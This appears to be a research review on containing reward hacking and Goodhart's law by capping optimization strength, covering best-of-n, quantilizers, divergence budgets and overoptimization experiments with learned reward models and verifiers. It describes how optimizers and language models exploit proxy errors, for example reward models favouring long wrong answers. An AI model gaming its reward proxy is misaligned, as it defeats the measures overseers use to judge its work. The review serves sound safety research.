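# Limiting Optimization Strength to Contain the Exploitation of Imperfect Models

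## What does it mean to exploit an imperfect model, and how is optimization measured?

An optimizer searches among options for one that scores well. The score usually comes from a model, such as a simulator, a learned estimate of human preferences, or a verifier, and every such model makes mistakes. Picking the option with the best score therefore tends to favor options the model overrates, and this tendency grows as the search gets stronger. Researchers discuss this problem as reward hacking or Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. One family of remedies limits how hard the optimizer can search, rather than relying on a perfect model.

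### A planner for a power grid

Suppose a planner draws control plans for an electricity grid from a source the operators trust, such as a program that imitates plans written by experienced engineers. Each plan sets which generators run, how much power each line carries, and what happens if a line trips. A simulator scores each plan on cost and reliability, and the operators run the one with the best score. One in 10,000 plans from the trusted source has a dangerous flaw, such as a setting that lets one failed line bring down its neighbours. The simulator leaves out that kind of failure, so it gives the flawed plans high scores. In the worst case, it scores them above every sound plan.

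The simulator's score is the proxy, the number the optimizer uses. The true value is what the operators care about, a grid that stays up at reasonable cost. The model error for a given plan is the gap between the two. The trusted source is the base distribution, and operators who ran the first plan it proposed would face only a one in 10,000 risk of harm.

They begin to optimize when they ask for several plans and compare them. The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n candidates independently from the base distribution, scores them all, and keeps the top one. It is also common with language models, where *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as drawing n responses from a reference model and returning the one with the highest reward. The proxy there is usually a reward model, a neural network that developers train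 to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Some theory finds best-of-n close to optimal in how much reward it gains for a given departure from the reference model, but *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* stresses that its effectiveness depends critically on the quality of the proxy.

### Exploitation without intent

The grid planner can exploit an imperfect model without any cunning. A plan's score is its true value plus an error, so selecting for high scores yields some plans with high true value, some with large favourable errors, and mostly plans with some of each.

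*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the arithmetic for the mildest version. Suppose an option's score is its true value X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed. If a chosen option scores above average, the expected share of that advantage that is real is Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). When the simulator's errors vary as much as the plans' true quality, a plan that scores ten points above average is on average only five points better. More search still helps under these assumptions, but by less than the scores suggest.

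The flaw in the grid example is worse, because the errors are rare, large and attached to plans that are actually bad. Gao and colleagues describe a related failure, in which selection pushes the options outside the range where the proxy was accurate. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true in its training data, and then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues measured true value with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement, and they expected this kind of failure to explain most of the decline in the gold score. Researchers call it overoptimization when the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls. It appeared even though Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

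A proxy can look good until someone optimizes it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieves. One of the paper's test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy there because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving. But the cars optimized for average speed blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway sped up, cars on the ramps stopped indefinitely, and the true reward (minus the total commute time) fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000. Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so data from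 the base policy gave almost no evidence of how the proxy would score that behaviour.

A system can overoptimize without hacking the reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense if its true value has fallen from its peak but is still higher than the base policy's.

### What this does to a safety guarantee

Testing can miss rare flaws, and some researchers want proofs instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative assurance, ideally a proof that anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

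The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. In the grid example, the simulator is the world model and "no cascading blackout" is the specification. A verifier could correctly prove that a flawed plan causes no blackout in the simulator, and the real grid would still fail. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and rank world models by how much safety each would give, from a trained black-box simulator near the bottom to models that engineers have formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law. They also offer a simple way to discount a guarantee for model error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of T steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. With ε at one in 10,000 and 100 steps, that is about 99%.

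Engineers who estimate ε on ordinary plans from the trusted source measure the simulator's reliability only on those plans, but a planner that searches for the best score runs different ones. The guarantee holds only as far as the model is accurate on the plans actually chosen. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about specifications, noting that a proxy for "harm" may track people's judgement well in normal situations but diverge from it when used as an optimization target. This seems to apply equally to world models.

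One objection to the programme is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that verification can take the world model's uncertainty into account, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both replies are fair, but uncertainty estimates are themselves model outputs, and a search can favour plans for which those estimates are too low. The framework helps somewhat by ruling out specifications that reward ever more extreme outcomes. A system should instead be able to satisfy its specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimize further.

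### Measuring optimization strength

Limiting optimization requires a unit to measure it in. The most direct unit is the number of candidates, n, which is easy to count and enforce but does not apply to optimizers that don't sample and compare candidates. Most of the alternatives compare the optimized choice with what would have happened otherwise, so they need a reference point. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposals, uses an assumed default distribution over outcomes. In this report, the reference point is the base distribution.

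The density ratio of an option is its probability under the optimized choice divided by its probability under the base distribution. A plan with a ratio of 5 is five times as likely to run as it would be without optimization. The largest density ratio over all options matters most for safety because it caps the risk even if no one knows which options are dangerous. If no plan becomes more than 16 times as likely, the flawed plans taken together cannot become more than 16 times as likely either.

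Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the optimized choice, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio under the base distribution. Adding one to it gives the average density ratio under the optimized choice. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) calls this average the coverage coefficient and uses it to express how well data from a reference policy covers an optimized one.

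For best-of-n, one short calculation gives all of these. Rank the options by score, and let u be the fraction of the base distribution that scores no higher than a given option. An ordinary draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and because the base density is 1 everywhere, this is also the density ratio. It is largest at the very top, u = 1, where it equals n. The average of its logarithm is ln n + (n−1) times the average of ln u, and for the highest of n draws the average of ln u is −1/n. So

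KL(best-of-n) = ln n − (n−1)/n.

At n = 16 this is about 1.84 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists several divergences, including the chi-squared divergence, which is (n−1)²/(2n−1).

| Candidates n | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 16 |
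| 256 | 4.55 | 127 | 256 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 6,249 | 12,500 |

The bottom row shows the largest search that Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours of GPU time.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a reward that is higher for 1. However many samples one draws, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same output twice. Mroueh showed that it is exact when every output has its own score and the scores vary continuously. For long texts or detailed grid plans, the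 approximation is usually harmless.

The use of bits comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which defines optimization power as log₂(1/q), where q is the fraction of unoptimized outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. An outcome that one random draw in 1,024 would match or beat counts as 10 bits. A reader objected at the time that the formula does not include the number of trials, and a lucky first draw does count for as many bits as a long search that reaches the same outcome. An agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution is called a "quantilizer" in the Jessica Taylor paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. Its largest density ratio is 1/q, and its KL divergence is ln(1/q) nats, or log₂(1/q) bits, which matches Yudkowsky's formula.

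Inverse temperature, β, suits methods that reshape the whole distribution. In the standard form, given by Mroueh, each option's new probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(β × score). At β = 0 nothing changes, and as β grows the choice concentrates on the top-scoring options. This distribution also exactly maximizes the expected score minus 1/β times the KL divergence, so a heavier penalty means a lower β. Beirami and colleagues and Coste and colleagues instead use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the reciprocal of the β used here. The effect of a given β also depends on the units of the score, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

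In reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a policy step by step towards higher reward, the natural way to measure optimization is to count training steps. But the effect of a step depends on the algorithm and its settings. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Most researchers therefore plot results against KL, but reinforcement learning reaches a far larger KL than best-of-n does for a similar result. Coste and colleagues' training runs, 3,000 steps in most cases, mostly stayed below a KL divergence of 150, while their largest best-of-n search reached only 8.4 nats. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimizers, because changes unrelated to the reward can produce a large divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially with little divergence.

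The small, well-aimed change is the worrying case for safety, as the grid example shows. Best-of-16 uses 1.84 nats and runs a flawed plan at most 0.16% of the time. Another optimizer could behave exactly like the trusted source except that it runs flawed plans 26% of the time. Its KL divergence would also be about 1.84 nats, but its largest density ratio would be around 2,600. The KL divergence stays low because it averages the logarithms of the density ratios, and the logarithm of 2,600 is only 7.9. This doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such an optimizer, but measuring KL divergence cannot rule it out.

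Under a fixed KL budget, making a flaw rarer does little to limit how often a policy can exploit it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proved that an action with base probability δ can rise to a probability of order 1/ln(1/δ) under such a budget, which shrinks very slowly as δ does. Under a fixed chi-squared budget, the maximum is of order √δ. If one plan in a billion is flawed, a KL budget of 1.84 nats still allows a policy that runs flawed plans about 10% of the time. Limiting the chi-squared divergence to that of best-of-16 would hold them below one in 10,000, and limiting the largest density ratio to 16 would hold them to 16 in a billion.

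## How does the harm grow as more candidates are searched?

Using best-of-n to search n plans multiplies the risk of choosing a flawed one by at most n. The kind of errors the model makes determines how fast the harm grows and whether the extra search is worth it. Errors that follow a bell curve do little damage, a rare flaw that always gets the top score does a lot of damage, and errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous fall in between.

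### Bell-curve errors and the optimizer's curse

Suppose the plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the simulator adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest-scoring of n plans then has an average score of √2 times the average maximum of n standard normal draws. By Gao and colleagues' formula, half of that average score is true value.

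| Candidates n | Winner's score | True value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Operators who took the score at face value would be more disappointed the more candidates they searched, but they would also get better plans. The gains shrink as the search grows, with 0.68 units of true value added by going from 10 candidates to 100 and only 0.43 by going from 1,000 to 10,000. For large n, the true value grows roughly as √(ln n). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found similarly slow growth with real reward models, up to a ceiling that depends on how much preference data was used to train the proxy.

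The overestimate is called the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's decision analysis paper *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It can occur even when the model is unbiased, and the errors don't have to be normal. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the short proof. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero when the estimates are unbiased.

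With three equally good options, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten it is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce it. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original figure of 0.22. Shared errors also reduce it. If the simulator misjudges electricity demand by the same amount for every plan, the ranking stays the same.

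Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the example above, this means halving every score. The forecast is then right on average, but the operators still pick the same plan, because halving every score doesn't change the order. If some plans' scores were noisier than others, the adjustment would change the ranking and improve the choice. So in this example the search does no harm, and capping n only loses value.

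### A rare flaw that always scores top

Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 has the dangerous flaw from the grid example, and that the simulator scores flawed plans above every sound one. The search returns a flawed plan whenever there is at least one among the n candidates. If p is the share of flawed plans, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is close to np as long as np is small. The risk therefore grows almost as fast as the n-fold ceiling allows.

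To weigh this against the benefits, we can assume that a flawed plan has a true value of −100 on the same scale as before, and that sound plans and their errors follow the bell curves above. The average outcome is then the gain from the first table times the chance of avoiding the flaw, minus 100 times the chance of hitting it.

| Candidates n | Chance of a flawed plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
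| 1 | 0.01% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 1.14 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | −7.4 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −62 |

The average peaks near n = 30 and then collapses, because the gain from searching flattens out while the risk keeps rising in proportion to n. Setting the marginal gain equal to the marginal loss gives a rough rule for the best n, where L is the loss from a flawed plan:

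n·√(ln n) ≈ 1/(2pL).

Here the right-hand side is 50, which gives a best n of about 28. If the loss were 1,000, the best n would fall to 4. If the flaw had a probability of one in a million and the loss were 100, the best n would be just under 2,000. The best n depends on the product pL, which is the expected loss from a single unoptimized draw.

Good average accuracy gives little protection. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a common arrangement in which a learned safety filter rejects some candidates and a reward model picks the best of the rest. They constructed a case in which a share ε of the candidates is unsafe but passes the filter, and the chance of picking an unsafe one when choosing among n candidates is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The filter's root-mean-square error is at most √ε. With ε at one in 10,000,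 this error is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet a search through 30,000 candidates picks an unsafe one 95% of the time.

With real reward models, answers that exploit a flaw don't always score highest, and the effect is milder when they don't. Wachi and colleagues also generated 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them, and kept the one with the highest reward. A separate classifier labeled 9.1% of the selected answers unsafe when there was one candidate and 13.4% when there were 256. With a different reward model and the same candidates, the rate fell to 6.8%. The same number of unsafe answers passed the filter in both runs, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked them against the safe ones.

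Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for this kind of contest. Suppose the scores of right answers and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, with right answers scoring higher on average but wrong answers more spread out. Small searches benefit from the higher average. In large searches the wider spread wins, because the top scores come from far out in the tail, and accuracy eventually falls to zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

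n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

The crossover point is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. If right answers score one unit higher on average than wrong answers and have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates when the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and at about 3,000 when they have one of 1.25. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, so the conditions for a late reversal seem to be common.

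*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the expected true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. This looks too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for options that the proxy ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Then the expected reward rises to 0.61 at three candidates, falls to about 0.05 at 45, and climbs back to 0.63 at 1,000. So results at small n, whether good or bad, are weak evidence about what happens at large n.

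### Heavy-tailed errors

As errors get larger, heavy-tailed ones become rarer much more slowly than thin-tailed ones, such as normally distributed errors, so a tiny share of them can be enormous. Earthquake sizes and financial returns often have heavy tails. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, showed that heavy-tailed errors can undo the benefit of selection even when they are unrelated to the plans' quality.

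They argue that with normal distributions, a very large error is so improbable that a high score most likely comes from a fairly large error combined with a fairly high true value. With heavy-tailed errors, a high score most likely comes from one enormous error on an otherwise ordinary plan. Requiring a higher score then selects for larger errors and stops selecting for value.

If true values follow a standard normal distribution, integration by parts turns this into a formula. Suppose the search picks at random among all options that score above a bar t, which is a simple stand-in for best-of-n. Their average true value is

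(density of scores at t) / (share of options scoring above t).

True value follows the rate at which options drop out as the bar rises. With normal errors, both keep growing. If the errors have an exponential tail, both level off. With heavy tails, both shrink to zero, which is the average true value in the base distribution.

In this example, the errors follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve where the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x³. The last column shows the result of the same selectivity if the errors were instead normal with the same variance.

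| Bar t | Share of options above it | True value, heavy-tailed errors | True value, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 in 9 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1 in 22 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1 in 180 | 0.52 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1 in 890 | 0.30 | 1.67 |
| 30 | 1 in 24,000 | 0.10 | 2.09 |

Gentle selection works better with the heavy-tailed errors because most of them are small. But the benefit peaks at around the top tenth of options and is mostly gone by the top thousandth.

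The general theorem appears in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), *Catastrophic Goodhart*. It says that the average true value of options scoring above t returns to the base average as t grows, under these conditions:

- The error and the true value are independent.
- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is "subexponential", which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is.
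- The tail of the true value is lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t. Formally, t^p × P(value > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

The proof splits the possible true values into four ranges. Extremely low true values contribute almost nothing, since they are rare and need a larger error to pass the bar. Moderately high ones contribute little because they still need a large error, and the two together are much rarer than one extreme error. A true value near t could pass the bar almost by itself, but the last condition makes this far rarer than an error of that size. For the remaining, ordinary true values, the error's tail is so flat near t that a slightly better plan is hardly more likely to pass than a slightly worse one, so selection leaves their distribution almost unchanged.

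Conversely, Kwa and colleagues proved that stronger selection raises the average true value without limit if the error is independent of the true value, the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, and the true value has no upper limit. When both tails are heavy, the heavier one dominates. If true value has the heavier tail, the effect of strong selection is almost entirely to raise true value.

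"Catastrophic" here only means that the benefit of the search disappears. As long as the errors are independent, selection cannot do worse than the base average, because for any given size of error, passing the bar requires a true value above some level, which can only raise the average. One reader objected that returning to the base average is hardly a catastrophe. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", where a neural network loses one skill while learning another, and that the failures their model leaves out are probably more important overall.

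Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and Kwa and colleagues concede that it seems not to hold in practice. Without it, selection can fail even when errors are thin-tailed and unbiased. In their example, the true value is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 for plans with true values between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. This makes the model more accurate about the best plans than it would be with independent errors. But the highest scores nearly all go to mediocre plans, because only their scores can be raised by error, and the average true value of the selected plans never rises much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it appears to be 1, because plans at the upper edge of the noisy range need the smallest error to reach a given high score.) Their technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), constructs an unbiased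 model for which selection does worse than a random pick by giving the worst plans the most extreme errors, which is close to what happens with the rare flaw.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Their clearest evidence was that the scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal. This suggests that heavy tails were not the main cause of overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors related to quality caused it instead. Heavy tails also make penalties on KL divergence ineffective, as a later section explains.

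### Types of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures by mechanism. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. This category includes both the bell-curve and the heavy-tailed errors, and it affects every inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Sometimes the model was a good approximation only for ordinary cases, like a simulator that leaves out cascading failures. In other cases the relationship changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The rare flaw is an example of extremal Goodhart. Distinguishing regressional from extremal errors is useful, but it isn't enough to determine how severe the harm is, since regressional errors can be harmless or can eliminate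 the whole benefit, depending on the tails of their distribution.

Two further types involve more than selection. Causal Goodhart happens when acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades without teaching them anything, and a large wind farm can slow the wind that its planners measured. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different aims, like the people in the (possibly apocryphal) story who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A cap on n is much less reassuring against an adversary, because p is no longer small if someone can plant flawed plans in the source.

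### What a cap gains

Capping the search at 30 candidates when operators could search 10,000 loses 1.28 units of true value if the errors are normal and independent and there is no flaw. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table above, the cap gains about three-quarters of a unit, treating best-of-n as a random pick from the top 1/n of options. If the one-in-10,000 flaw is present, the cap gains about 63 units. Operators who think there is more than a 2% chance that such a flaw exists should therefore prefer the cap, even if they expect it to reduce true value most of the time. The break-even chance would be about 16% if a flawed plan caused a loss of 10 units rather than 100.

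To find out which case applies, *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes measuring how true value varies with score rank on an audit set, and using the result to decide when to cap the search. Rank is useful here because random checks are a poor way to find rare flaws. Operators would have to inspect about 30,000 random plans without finding a flaw to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is flawed. If flawed plans score highest, operators could instead split 30,000 random plans into three equal batches and inspect only the top scorer in each. There is a 95% chance that at least one of those three is flawed if the overall rate is one in 10,000. This only works if inspectors can recognize the flaw, and it misses flaws that score well without reaching the top.

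## What happens when language models are optimized harder against a learned reward?

Measuring how true value changes under optimization takes a lot of human work, because someone has to judge the chosen answers at every level of search. Gao and colleagues avoided most of this work by using a gold reward model in place of human judges. Most later experiments on overoptimization copy their design or were designed in response to it.

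### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for its InstructGPT system, and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of answers to prompts, and this "gold" model marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

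The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's average reward is set to zero, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·ln d).

Here α governs the early gains and β the later losses, and both vary by method and proxy. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The other formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very light training.

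Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

These distances take very different amounts of work to cover. If best-of-n peaks at 100 candidates, or 3.6 nats, it would lose all its gains only at 14.5 nats, which takes about 5 million candidates. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaks at 1,000 steps would lose all its gains by about 2,700. Both figures are extrapolated from the fitted curves, but they suggest that overshooting the peak is much easier in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n.

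Plotting the gold reward against the proxy score instead of KL makes the two methods look more alike. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores but reaches a higher peak gold reward.

### Bigger proxies, more data and KL penalties

Larger proxies did better. Their coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of parameter count, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak reward for a given proxy size. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across sizes and let only β fall as the proxies grew.

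More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues tested policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

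During training, developers often reduce the reward by a penalty for KL divergence. In this experiment, the penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence, so its effect on the gold reward was much like that of stopping early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so the proxy overstated the gold reward by more. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

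Coste and colleagues later found that a KL penalty could prevent overoptimization by itself, but only at a weight that significantly reduced performance. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports better results for KL constraints. It compares KL-constrained training with a method that rewards varied output and ignores the distance from the starting policy. Well-tuned KL-constrained runs stayed close to the starting policy and remained stable, while the alternative was fragile. Under the alternative, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL divergences similar to those that 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without immediately collapsing. A KL limit that works for one model may therefore be too loose for another.

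### How far a given amount of data supports optimization

Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget.

They derive this from a simple model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. No policy within the budget can then gain more than

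σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K limits the gain in average reward because the base policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so the rewards of those choices are normally distributed around the mean, with standard deviation σ. By a standard inequality, a policy within K nats of the base policy can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

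The number of comparisons, M, limits the expected gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels carry no information about any other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared responses suit a given prompt. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could only pick the best one, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

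A constructed example comes close to this ceiling. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the responses that suit the prompt and returns the highest-ranked. For large budgets, this gains about σ√(2·min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so the ceiling exceeds this gain by a factor of at most about √2. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy, if one ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win.

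To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, at 300 per prompt. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, which was too close to show whether the square root is needed. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the curve with the square root fit significantly better. When simulated noise flipped a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95–96%. An idealized form of KL-penalized training gave results similar to those of best-of-n.

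The formula implies that more data adds little to the gain once the dataset is large. If we ignore constants and set p to 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) from 3.21 to 3.55, which increases the gain by 11%. The same tenfold increase starting from 600 comparisons would increase it by 17%. Doubling the gain at 30,000 comparisons would require quadrupling ln M, which takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ comparisons.

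Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log M, where M is the amount of data. Ten times more data would allow about 2.3 more nats, or roughly ten times as many candidates in best-of-n. The more cautious figure from their construction is half that increase in nats, or about three times as many candidates. A team that has found a good n for one dataset could use this rule to choose n for a larger one, but the rule doesn't determine the starting budget.

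The evidence for the budget rule is weaker than the evidence for the law, because the fits concern the height of the peak rather than its location, which the rule describes. The theory also doesn't predict that true reward will decline after the peak. In the constructed example, the proxy is each response's expected true reward given the data, so raising the proxy can never lower the expected true reward, and optimizing beyond log M has no benefit. Real proxies fall short of this ideal, so optimizing them too hard can lower true reward.

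### Replications

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. In their main runs they mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons, since human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. Optimizing against a single proxy again led to overoptimization.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested a remedy that trains five proxy reward models, differing only in their random seeds, and combines their scores cautiously. The combined score is either the lowest of the five or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither of these scores led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 candidates, whereas the plain average did when the training labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores also needed a small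 KL penalty to prevent overoptimization, with a twentieth of the weight that a single proxy required.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the rise and fall by checking whether the chosen answers were correct, without using a gold model. A 3-billion-parameter language model produced up to 512 answers per question, and a reward model picked one. The questions came from GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks).

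They also tested a correction they call caution. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its prediction error on a new answer indicates how unusual that answer is. Subtracting this error from the reward makes unusual answers less likely to be chosen.

| Questions | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With caution, n = 512 | Caution alone, n = 512 |
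|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, the reward model hurt performance so much that leaving it out worked best. In one GSM8K example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. On another question, it ranked a short, correct answer 976th. Caution favours answers in the expected format, so part of the improvement may come from formatting rather than better reasoning.

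### Imperfect verifiers of mathematics and code

Where answers are right or wrong, developers can train or write a verifier instead of modelling preferences. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to score many candidate solutions and chose the highest-scoring one. For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs. A system can keep sampling programs until one passes.

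In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied resampling with incomplete tests. They used the standard tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, as the verifier, and much more thorough tests to judge whether programs were correct. Resampling cannot change the share of passing programs that are correct, so this share caps accuracy however large the search. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones. For some of these models, the cap was below GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt.

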